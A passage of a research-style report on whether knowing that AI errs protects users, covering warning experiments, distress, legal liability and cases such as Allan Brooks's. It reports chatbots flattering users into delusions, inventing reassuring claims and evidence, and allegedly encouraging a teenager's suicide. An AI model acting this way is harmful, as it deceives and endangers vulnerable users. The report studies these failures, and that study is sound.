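| With the answer unstated | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated each made people reject significantly more bad advice, but people also tended to follow less of the good advice. The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio, and the only one that improved both columns. But the ratio can rise while people do worse. In the invented example at the start of this section, it rises from 1.16 to 1.49 while the score falls from 71 to 67.

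The success of the plain disclaimer was a surprise, and it may not be robust. No intervention improved the ratio in the jar task, however strictly the researchers defined following the advice. The researchers tested the ratio 12 times across both tasks and acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of tests. If no intervention worked and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false success. The tests overlapped, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

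The final scores on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the four groups either. People got 36% right alone and 46% right with advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it. In the jar task, leaving the answer unstated made people ignore good advice much more often, perhaps because they didn't want to do the arithmetic. Bo and colleagues also found that people's confidence in their logic answers rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

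### Why the results differ

Warnings seem to work better against factual errors than against shifts of opinion. People who suspect a factual error can look up the right answer, but they may not notice when their view of fracking has moved a little, and they would have nothing to look up if they did. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery worked just as well on people who believed it came from an AI.

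In Vicente and Matute's experiments, some of the pictures people judged after the AI was off had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so there was no right answer. In the first two experiments, people who had seen a warning were not significantly less likely than others to judge these pictures in the direction of the AI's bias. In the second, the rates were 59% with the warning and 66% without it, although the warning clearly reduced errors on pictures that did have a right answer.

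A warning's success may also depend on whether people have the means to check the answer. They could count the cells in the tissue pictures, rework the logic questions or look up the medical questions online, and at least one warning helped in each of these tasks. They couldn't count the beans hidden inside a jar, and the disclaimer did not improve the ratio in that task. This would explain why a warning is less useful to people who ask about things they don't understand, and suggests that a link to the court's own page would help the tenant more than another reminder. But it can't be the whole explanation, because although the medical students had relevant knowledge, the ChatGPT disclaimer didn't change how far they followed its advice.

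Specific warnings look more promising than disclaimers. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which people who read about where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors in three different tasks. They also report that telling people no source data exist has changed what they do. But the people who learned that their writing assistant was biased also received a specific warning, and it made no difference. Specific warnings probably help only when they tell people what to check.

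The evidence is less clear on whether a warning should come before an answer or inside it. Warnings inside answers, such as the tutor's reminders and "I'm not sure, but", mostly helped at least a little. Warnings given beforehand had some success in the tissue experiments and none in the writing experiment. But these experiments also differed in their tasks, their participants and how often the AI was wrong. To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same warning in both places within one experiment.

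### Warning fatigue

People may learn to ignore a warning that they see all the time, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. A typical participant spent under 10 minutes on the comparison of three interventions, about 13 or 14 minutes on the second and third tissue experiments, and about 20 minutes on the medical questions. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day could see the same warning under the chat window 3,650 times a year. People may also learn to ignore reminders that a chatbot is not a person.

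There is weak evidence that warnings lose some of their effect within a quarter of an hour. In the third tissue experiment, participants with AI, including those who had read the warning, made more errors in the second half of the pictures that the AI always got wrong than in the first half. The warning may have worn off, or participants may have trusted the AI more after seeing it get most pictures right. Todkar suggests that people already overlook banners about AI, but the evidence is slight because it rests on the same measure on which disclaimers that weren't there got high ratings.

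The usual explanation for warning fatigue is that most alarms are false. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time and shows a disclaimer under every answer, 97% of its disclaimers are false alarms. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely, or varying them within the conversation to make them less predictable. By the earlier calculation from Steyvers and colleagues' results, if a chatbot warned only about the 100 answers in 1,000 that it was least sure of, it would flag about 11 of the 30 errors. About 11% of its warnings would then be justified, instead of 3%.

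The other 19 wrong answers would carry no warning, and users might take that to mean they were safe. If users checked every answer with a warning, and every check worked, they would catch 11 errors by checking 100 answers. If they saw no warnings but checked half of all answers, they would catch 15 errors by checking 500. Selective warnings make checking more efficient, but they could leave people worse protected if they replace a habit of checking.

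Chatbots include warnings in their medical answers far less often than they used to. Sonali Sharma of Stanford University and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of language models' answers to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. Fewer warnings may mean less warning fatigue, and a user who asks about a common cold probably doesn't need one. But if newer models behave the same way, someone who asks about the dose of a heart drug may see no warning except the line under the chat window.

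## What changes when the user is in distress?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were calm volunteers who lost little if the AI was wrong. The tenant with the eviction notice might instead open it after a long day, panic, and ask a chatbot at midnight about the deadline. Distress ranges from nerves before an exam to mania or psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), and its effects vary across that range. Psychologists studied many of these effects long before chatbots existed. Their findings give several reasons to expect distress to make awareness of AI unreliability less useful, and a few to expect the opposite.

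### How distress affects the four steps

Distress probably has the least effect on the first step, knowing that AI makes mistakes, because people don't forget this when they panic. But knowing that AI invents citations doesn't help someone much when their question is whether their partner still loves them.

Some kinds of distress may even help with the second step, believing that the risk applies to oneself. In 2014 Christoph Korn, Tali Sharot and colleagues found that people with major depression took bad news about their own risks as seriously as good news, while healthy people gave good news more weight. In 2018 Neil Garrett and colleagues found a similar pattern in volunteers who expected to give a stressful speech and in anxious firefighters on duty. Both studies asked people to revise their risk estimates, a disputed method. The kind of distress matters too. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher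 Keltner reported in 2001 that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and angry people judged them optimistically. An anxious person can also be pessimistic about an illness but optimistic about the chatbot explaining it.

The third step, remembering the risk at the moment of use, looks more fragile. The economist George Loewenstein described a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which people in a calm state mispredict what they will do when they are in pain, afraid or craving something. In a 1984 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski, women wanted to avoid anaesthesia a month before giving birth, wanted it during active labour, and preferred to avoid it again a month after the birth. Their change of mind during labour wasn't necessarily a mistake, since they had learned how much it hurts, but they hadn't predicted it. In 2008 Michael Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues found that smokers who weren't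 craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would want one when they were. A chatbot user may likewise sincerely tell a pollster that they always check medical advice, and then not check on the night their child has a fever.

Stress can also interfere with the fourth step, spotting the error and acting. In 1987 Giora Keinan gave 101 students decision problems on a computer and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to choose an answer before they had looked at all the options, even though they had no time limit. But Eran Chajut and Daniel Algom found in 2003 that people under stress were better at ignoring irrelevant information. A stressed user might therefore read the chatbot's answer closely and still overlook the small print under it.

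People are also slower to question an answer they want to hear. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had students test their saliva with a strip of paper that would supposedly reveal an enzyme deficiency. Students who got bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Similarly, someone frightened about a lump may double-check a chatbot's alarming answer but accept a reassuring one without checking. But anxious people often read ambiguous information as threatening, so some may reject reassurance that is correct.

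Finally, a distressed user may have nobody else to ask. Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear* describes a survey of 4,600 people, in which most of those who used AI for emotional support wanted help with stress and anxiety. The researchers point out that a chatbot is often free and answers in the middle of the night, when a therapist can't. However, people with higher incomes were more likely to use and trust AI for emotional support, so lack of money doesn't explain most of the use.

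These effects work in opposite directions, but they are unlikely to cancel out. With the invented pass rates for the four steps, 13.5% of people were protected. If distress raised the second rate from 60% to 80%, because people feel more at risk, but lowered the last two from 50% to 30% each, the protected share would fall to about 6.5%. Even if distress removed self-exemption completely, raising the second rate to 100%, the share would be only about 8%.

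### How people come to confide in a chatbot

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 adults who used AI for emotional support at least weekly. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, gave interviews, and in most cases shared chat transcripts. Some recalled that at first they had seen no point in telling a machine about their feelings. Nine began using AI for emotional support after using it for other things, sometimes by accident. Eleven came to trust the chatbot more after confirming what it told them, for example when it matched what a doctor had said. Seventeen learned to steer its replies, and for 11 the chatbot became a habit or a kind of companion.

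Thirteen of these people worried about misleading or inappropriate replies, and 12 about flattery, addiction or isolation. But their awareness of the risks also gave them a reason to trust the chatbot, because 21 said they were in control of the conversation and most relied on their own judgment of its replies. Many thought users were mainly responsible for bad outcomes, which is close to the claim this report is testing. Volpato and colleagues caution that participants were probably thinking of users in general, and might answer differently about harm to themselves.

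People find it harder to judge a reply when it comforts them. One participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative and feared the relative would come to their home. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in this situation and that none of them had been found or harassed. It had no such experience, and the participant couldn't check a claim about people who didn't exist.

Nearly half of the participants thought that people with severe problems, such as deep depression or schizophrenia, shouldn't rely on AI for support. They may have been exempting themselves from the risk, but they may also have been right that they were different, because Volpato and colleagues excluded people who were taking mental health medication. That exclusion also means the study provides little evidence about users in acute crisis, and a sample of 24 volunteers can't show how common any of these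 patterns are.

Volpato and colleagues also cite a study of AI support for social anxiety. People with milder symptoms trusted the AI less because of its inaccuracy and poor grasp of their situation, while people with more severe symptoms came to trust it because it seemed empathetic and didn't judge them. If that pattern holds generally, the people a wrong answer could hurt most are also the least likely to lose trust in the AI because of its inaccuracy. But the study measured trust, not whether anyone followed bad advice.

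Larger surveys give firmer numbers but weaker evidence about causes. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 US adults for a 2026 study in JAMA Network Open and found that daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. The survey was cross-sectional, measuring each person once, so it can't show whether heavy use lowered people's mood, low mood led them to use AI, or something else, such as losing a job, caused both. The same uncertainty about cause applies to two studies by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness and emotional dependence.

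### A man who asked for a reality check

Allan Brooks's case is the best-documented one of a user who doubted a chatbot and still believed it. Brooks was a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. The New York Times told his story in August 2025, and DT Next reprinted it as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

Brooks had used chatbots for a couple of years to get recipes and advice during a divorce, and once to ask whether his dog would survive eating a shepherd's pie. The answers had always seemed right, and his trust had grown. In May 2025, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation moved on to physics, and ChatGPT began to praise his remarks. It called his vague idea about numbers and time revolutionary.

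Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, was sceptical. About eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed famous people who had no formal degrees. Over the next three weeks he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and the chatbot reassured him each time. Meanwhile, it told him that his formula had cracked the encryption that protects payments and that he must warn the authorities. He wrote to security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. When almost nobody replied, ChatGPT said this was because his findings were so serious.

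Brooks also showed a screenshot to his best friend, who thought he might be onto something, and several friends came to share his belief. None of them could judge the mathematics either. Brooks skipped meals, slept little and used more cannabis. Throughout this period, ChatGPT displayed a notice under the conversation that it can make mistakes.

Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini replied that the chance of it being real was close to 0%. After a long argument, ChatGPT admitted it had made the story up. Gemini wasn't necessarily a better model. When the reporters gave excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both models went along with the delusion as ChatGPT had. Gemini had helped Brooks because it received the whole story at once, without the three weeks of build-up.

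Brooks therefore passed three of the four steps. He doubted the chatbot, applied that doubt to his own case and remembered it dozens of times, but he took his doubts to the chatbot itself. If 50 checks had each had an independent 10% chance of exposing the error, the chance of all of them failing would have been about 0.5% (0.9^50). The checks failed together because each reply depended on the same conversation.

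It is less clear that distress explains Brooks's case. He began with a casual question and had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. His belief may have led to the long hours and lost sleep, which may then have strengthened it.

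### How a conversation can strengthen a false belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that the Human Line Project, which collects reports of cases like Brooks's, had recorded almost 300 by early 2026. They link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. Like Brooks, he came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him but carried on using it.

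Reports like these can't show how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot, but they suggest that the pattern differs from a typical psychotic illness. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his team found clear delusional beliefs in the cases they analysed, but no hallucinations or disordered thought. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations themselves and reports that the chatbots attributed great significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's belief.

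*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how users and chatbots influence each other, found that the strongest influence sustaining delusional content was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies, so flattery may not be the main reason such conversations continue. That consistency would explain why asking ChatGPT again was a poor check. The more often it had told Brooks that the discovery was real, the more its next answer would tend to match.

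Users and chatbots also seem to influence each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. The employee began by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in one speaker's message predicted more in the other's next message, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and no human took part, so the result shows how a chatbot can adapt to a paranoid user, not how a real person would respond. The researchers say much of their account is speculative, but two of them, who are clinicians, report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging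 psychosis and mania.

Chandra and colleagues tested whether knowing about flattery would protect a perfectly rational user. Their simulated user must decide between a true claim and a false one, and initially considers them equally likely. In each round, the user states an opinion, the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence, and the user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. In the simulated world, 60% of the evidence supports the true claim and 40% supports the false one.

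Each misleading item multiplies the odds on the false claim by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each accurate item divides them by 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false claim, the user must hear 12 more misleading items than accurate ones. This happens in under 1% of conversations if the chatbot picks evidence at random, but about half of users end up certain of the false claim if it always flatters them, inventing evidence where necessary.

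Limiting the chatbot to true statements helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it has two true items to choose from, each with a 40% chance of being misleading, and picks whichever suits the user. A user who voices the false claim hears a misleading item if at least one of the two is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who voices the true claim hears one only if both are, which happens 16% of the time. In the model, people voice a claim more often as they become surer of it, so once a user is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, the chatbot's true statements will on average give them more evidence for it than against it.

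Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them and estimated from its replies how often it did. These users became certain of the false claim far less often, which is good evidence that awareness helps. But when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies, they still became certain of the claim significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the flattery became easier to detect. Informed users did worse against a chatbot that selected true facts than against one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

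The model is a limited guide to real people because its simulated user starts at 50:50, with no background knowledge, whereas most people would think it very unlikely that they had just revolutionised mathematics. If the simulated user began by giving the false claim a 1 in 1,000 chance, they would need 29 more misleading items than accurate ones instead of 12. Distress may matter here because mania can make a grand idea seem likely from the start, and Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Unlike the simulated user, real people can also close the chat and ask somebody else.

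### How many users show signs of crisis

The best figures on users in crisis come from a provider, OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people showed possible signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The last column applies those rates to the 900 million weekly users the company reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

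| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts less explicit signs) | 1,350,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,350,000 |

The groups overlap, so adding up the last column would count some people more than once. The rates may also have changed since October 2025. Neither the February post nor OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gave updated rates.

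OpenAI warns that its estimates are sensitive to how it measures them, because the signs it looks for are so rare. Suppose that 0.05% of users really have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and that the detection system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. The system would report 0.07%, and more than 40% of the people it flagged would be false alarms. A system that missed more cases could report too low a rate.

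The figures show that people in crisis are a predictable part of ChatGPT's audience, but not that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis, since any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide in 2025, was one such user. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that the company's protections for teenagers had not worked as parents would expect.

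### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York requires AI companions to remind users at least every three hours during continued use that they are talking to a machine. In a 2026 article in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the communication researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may fail to protect lonely or distressed users, or may harm them. People who seek out a chatbot for company usually know what it is, so they learn nothing new from a reminder. Some confide in it because it isn't a person who might judge them. And someone who feels that only the chatbot supports them may feel lonelier after a reminder that it isn't human.

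In interviews by Volpato and colleagues, 17 of the 24 participants felt safer from judgment or gossip with AI than with people. One described it as a best friend while noting that it had no face, body or real emotions. Some also thought that AI was objective because it wasn't human. For them, a reminder that a chatbot isn't human might increase trust in its opinion of a quarrel or a business idea. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs shifted more when they saw a chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. This is another reason to doubt that such reminders help, because they don't make the chatbot seem less intelligent.

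Some evidence also favours reminders. Volpato and colleagues concluded that the chatbots' warm, personal language seemed to discourage people from remembering they were talking to a machine. In eight participants' transcripts, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or to be present, with phrases such as "I feel this in my bones". A person who has started to believe such claims might benefit from a correction, although a notice every three hours would compete with everything the chatbot wrote in between.

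The claim that reminders hurt lonely people is still a prediction, because Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not test it in a trial. It is plausible for some users. Many young adults expressed doubts to Pew about chatbots and loneliness, but public opinion can't show whether reminders cause harm.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Some distressed people say chatbots help them, and any case for keeping them away from chatbots has to take account of that. In the study by Volpato and colleagues, 22 of 24 participants described feeling better during or after their conversations, with less stress or a clearer idea of what to do. One talked to their partner using a method the chatbot had taught them, and said things improved. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Both studies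 recruited people who were already using AI, so they left out anyone who had tried it and given up.

Trials give stronger evidence for chatbots that specialists design for treatment. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers trained for mental health care, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among the depressed participants who used it, a much larger improvement than in the group waiting for access. A waiting list is a weak comparison, however, because people who wait get no attention. Staff also monitored the conversations, so the result does not carry over to an unsupervised general chatbot.

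People can also feel better because they believe something false. The participant whose chatbot invented reassuring cases may well have slept better that night. Relief may be all that matters to someone worried about an exam, but it could lead someone in real danger to delay calling the police or a doctor. That makes it hard to say when emotional support has become overreliance. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that the threshold is fairly clear for factual answers, but that nobody has an equivalent test for how much comfort from a machine is too much.

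### Does distress itself cause overreliance?

None of these AI studies varied how distressed people were and then measured how often they followed wrong answers, let alone among people who already knew that AI makes mistakes. *From Reliance to Overreliance* notes that most of the evidence on emotional reliance comes from self-reports, online forums and chat logs. The idea that distress weakens the protection that awareness gives is therefore a reasonable inference from general psychology, simulations and cases like Brooks's, but researchers have not yet tested it directly.

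In a fairly simple test, researchers could put half of the volunteers through a mock job interview, a common way to cause mild stress, and leave the other half calm. Half of each group would then read about a chatbot's known errors, and everyone would get help from that chatbot, which would sometimes be wrong. If the information reduced overreliance among calm volunteers but not stressed ones, stress would be blocking the benefit of awareness. The researchers would also have to count the correct answers that volunteers rejected, since stressed people might distrust everything.

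Such an experiment could not reproduce a night of panic about an eviction, let alone a psychotic episode, and no ethics committee would let researchers give false answers to people in crisis. The best available evidence about these users will probably come from real conversations, shared with their consent, in which researchers can find the errors afterwards and see whether the user was in distress at the time.

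## Does the law shift responsibility to users when a risk is common knowledge?

Allan Brooks, who asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, is now suing OpenAI. California's courts are handling his case together with several others under a Superior Court order of February 2026. OpenAI can answer such suits by arguing that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. American courts have heard similar arguments from the makers of cigarettes and factory machines. The argument works best against claims that the seller gave no warning, and much less well against claims that the seller could have made the product safer.

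### American rules on well-known dangers

Product liability law makes sellers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. Each state has its own version, but courts often draw on the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it.

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, makes a seller liable for an unreasonably dangerous defective product even if the seller took every possible care. Under comment i, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than ordinary consumers would expect, given what their community commonly knows. Good whiskey therefore isn't unreasonably dangerous just because it makes people drunk, and good tobacco isn't unreasonably dangerous just because smoking may be harmful. Whiskey that contains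 a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a toxic by-product of distilling, is unreasonably dangerous. A provider would argue that an occasional wrong answer is a commonly known risk, like drunkenness. Brooks could reply that three weeks of encouragement for a delusion is more like the fusel oil, a danger ordinary users wouldn't expect.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) treats warnings and design separately. Comment j to section 2 generally excuses sellers from warning about risks that are obvious or that users generally know, partly because such warnings tell people nothing new and may lead them to ignore warnings about less familiar dangers. Researchers have the same worry about putting a disclaimer under every chatbot answer.

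Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. Most Americans know that chatbots get facts wrong, so a provider might not need to warn them of that. It is much less clear that they know a chatbot's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, is suing OpenAI over the boy's conversations with ChatGPT. Habib said that if his son had known there was a risk, "he wouldn't have touched it", according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). People who complain of a missing warning usually also have to show that a proper warning would have changed what the user did, and Habib's statement bears on that.

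Common knowledge of a risk is a weaker defense when the complaint is about a product's design. In 1950 New York's highest court threw out a claim by a farmer whose hands were caught in an onion-topping machine, because the danger was obvious. The court abandoned that rule in 1976, in the case of a worker whose hand was caught in an unguarded printing press. The worker had known of the danger, but the court held that this alone did not excuse a manufacturer that could have fitted a guard.

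The Restatement (Third) follows the later approach. A design is defective if the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Comment l adds that a warning does not make up for leaving out a safer design that was reasonably available, partly because some users may not receive the warning and others may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow it. Experiments on AI have found similar limits to warnings.

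Research on AI warnings can help either side in court. A provider can cite studies in which disclaimers changed nothing to argue that one more warning would not have prevented the harm. But the same studies help a user who sues over the design, because they suggest that a provider who relied on a disclaimer should have expected it to fail. The user would still need to identify a better design and, in many states, show that it was practical. That is easier for a chatbot that keeps talking about suicide than for one that sometimes gives a wrong date, since nobody yet knows how to build a chatbot that makes no factual errors.

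### What a careless user loses

A court can find a product defective and still reduce the user's damages. Under comment n of the Restatement (Second), a user who merely fails to discover a defect, or to guard against the possibility of one, can recover in full, but a user who discovers the defect, understands the danger and unreasonably goes ahead recovers nothing. Under that rule, a user who knew only that chatbots make mistakes could recover in full, because they had not discovered that this particular answer was wrong.

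Most states have since replaced this with comparative fault, in which a jury divides responsibility between the two sides by percentage. The Restatement (Third) allows juries to count a careless failure to discover a defect, but notes that buyers generally have little reason to be on guard for defects in a new product. Chatbot users have more reason to be on guard, since the company told them to check its answers.

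Suppose a patient follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine and suffers a loss of $200,000, and both the patient and the provider were negligent. How much the patient could recover would depend on state law.

| Rule for negligence claims | Patient 40% at fault | Patient 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault (California) | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Modified comparative fault (most states) | $120,000 | $0 |
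| Contributory negligence (a few states, such as Virginia) | $0 | $0 |

A provider could therefore owe nothing in one state and $80,000 in another on the same facts. Juries also judge a child's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience. The law generally makes no such allowance for an adult's mental illness, although some courts do when the ill person is the one who was hurt.

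Contract terms protect providers less than their wording suggests. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a disclaimer or waiver does not defeat a valid product liability claim for personal injury caused by a new product. A term that puts use at the customer's "sole risk" may still be evidence that the customer received a warning. In California, a minor can usually cancel a contract, and the minor's heirs can do so if the minor has died.

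The tenant who missed the appeal deadline would probably get nothing from product liability law, whoever was at fault, because it mostly covers injury and property damage, not purely financial losses. The tenant would have to rely on contract law, consumer protection law or a claim that the provider negligently gave false information. OpenAI's terms would matter more in those claims, especially under contract law.

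### How the argument fared for tobacco

The best-known test of common knowledge in American law is the litigation over cigarettes. Rose Cipollone, a smoker, died of lung cancer, and in 1988 a New Jersey jury found that the manufacturer Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, when federal law began to require labels on cigarette packets. But the jury also found that Cipollone had knowingly taken the risk and was 80% responsible, so her estate got nothing for the missing warning. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because the company's advertising had made promises about safety. An appeals court set the award aside, and the family eventually dropped the case.

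In 1988, a federal appeals court ruled in *Roysdon v. R.J. Reynolds* that the dangers of smoking were common knowledge, so cigarettes were not unreasonably dangerous under Tennessee law. In *American Tobacco v. Grinnell* in 1997, the Texas Supreme Court accepted that people generally knew smoking was bad for their health when Wiley Grinnell started in 1952, but not that they knew it was addictive. The claim that the company should have warned of addiction could therefore continue.

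*Grinnell* is the most useful precedent for chatbot users because it distinguishes between knowing that a product can hurt people and knowing how it keeps them using it. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" covers invented facts, but a court that followed *Grinnell* might ask separately whether people knew that a chatbot could flatter them into dependence.

Internal documents also weakened the companies' defence by showing that they had understood the dangers while publicly casting doubt on them. In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court allowed thousands of smokers to rely on a jury's findings that the companies had sold defective cigarettes and concealed information about them. Those smokers still had to prove their own cases, and juries often assigned them part of the blame. The courts could hold the companies partly responsible without settling the dispute over what smokers believe about their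 own risk.

### A radio host and a journalist who knew better

The leading American ruling on chatbot errors is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. It concerned defamation (a false statement that damages someone's reputation), not product liability. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the opinion at length.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a false accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokespeople. Riehl found the answer suspicious and established within about 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defaming him to Riehl.

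The court gave three reasons for ruling against Walters, each sufficient on its own. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts", because ChatGPT's training data ended before the lawsuit began, Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors, and he knew from experience that the chatbot made things up.

The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would hallucinate. The court replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took. As a public figure, Walters also had to meet the higher standard of "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.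 OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Walters did not contest this.

Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and he had not asked for a retraction, as Georgia law requires for punitive damages in such a case.

Disclaimers helped OpenAI in two ways. They were a reason why Riehl would not have believed the answer, and a false accusation does little damage if the only person who reads it doesn't believe it. They were also evidence that the company had been careful. But they did not show that Walters had accepted a risk, because he wasn't the user, hadn't agreed to any terms in that conversation, and had no chance to check the answer before Riehl saw it.

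The reasoning in *Walters* applies much less well to a user who believes a wrong answer and acts on it. Riehl was unusual in passing all four steps from awareness to protection, and the tenant knew far less about the subject than he did. *Walters* shows that a court may give weight to a disclaimer when a sceptical professional saw it and checked the answer, but it doesn't settle how much weight the same disclaimer should get when an ordinary user relied on the answer.

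In a July 2026 article for the media law blog Inforrm, the lawyer Nataly Tedone argued that the court's assumption may become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more and verify it less. Providers would then find it harder to argue, as their chatbots improve, that no reasonable reader takes the answers as fact. Eric Goldman's blog raises the opposite possibility, that cases like this have no future if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim. It also warns against reading much into such a weak case.

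*Walters* is even less useful for judging cases that involve users in distress. The court asked what a reasonable reader with Riehl's experience would have believed, which is a fair test for a journalist at work. A frightened person at midnight may have seen the same disclaimer and know just as well that chatbots make mistakes. If a court applied the same test to that person, it would treat their general awareness as the careful doubt that Riehl actually had.

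### Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) raises that problem in a case involving a death. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died. Four of their seven claims are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both negligence and strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The others are for unfair business practices, wrongful death and the harm Adam suffered before he died.

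The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say it gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. They blame deliberate design choices, including a memory for personal details, human-like expressions of empathy, and sycophancy. No court has decided whether these allegations are true. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines also argue ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. That argument resembles comment i, except that here the question of what people commonly know could help the family.

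OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had thought about suicide for several years before using it. TechSpot quotes OpenAI's argument that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI also cited its rule against asking about self-harm and its term against relying on output as "a sole source of truth".

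That last term fits the case poorly. The Raines' main complaint is that the chatbot encouraged Adam and helped him plan, not that he believed a false statement. Checking every fact would not have protected a user against that encouragement and help. The term would matter much more in a case about a wrong dose or a wrong date.

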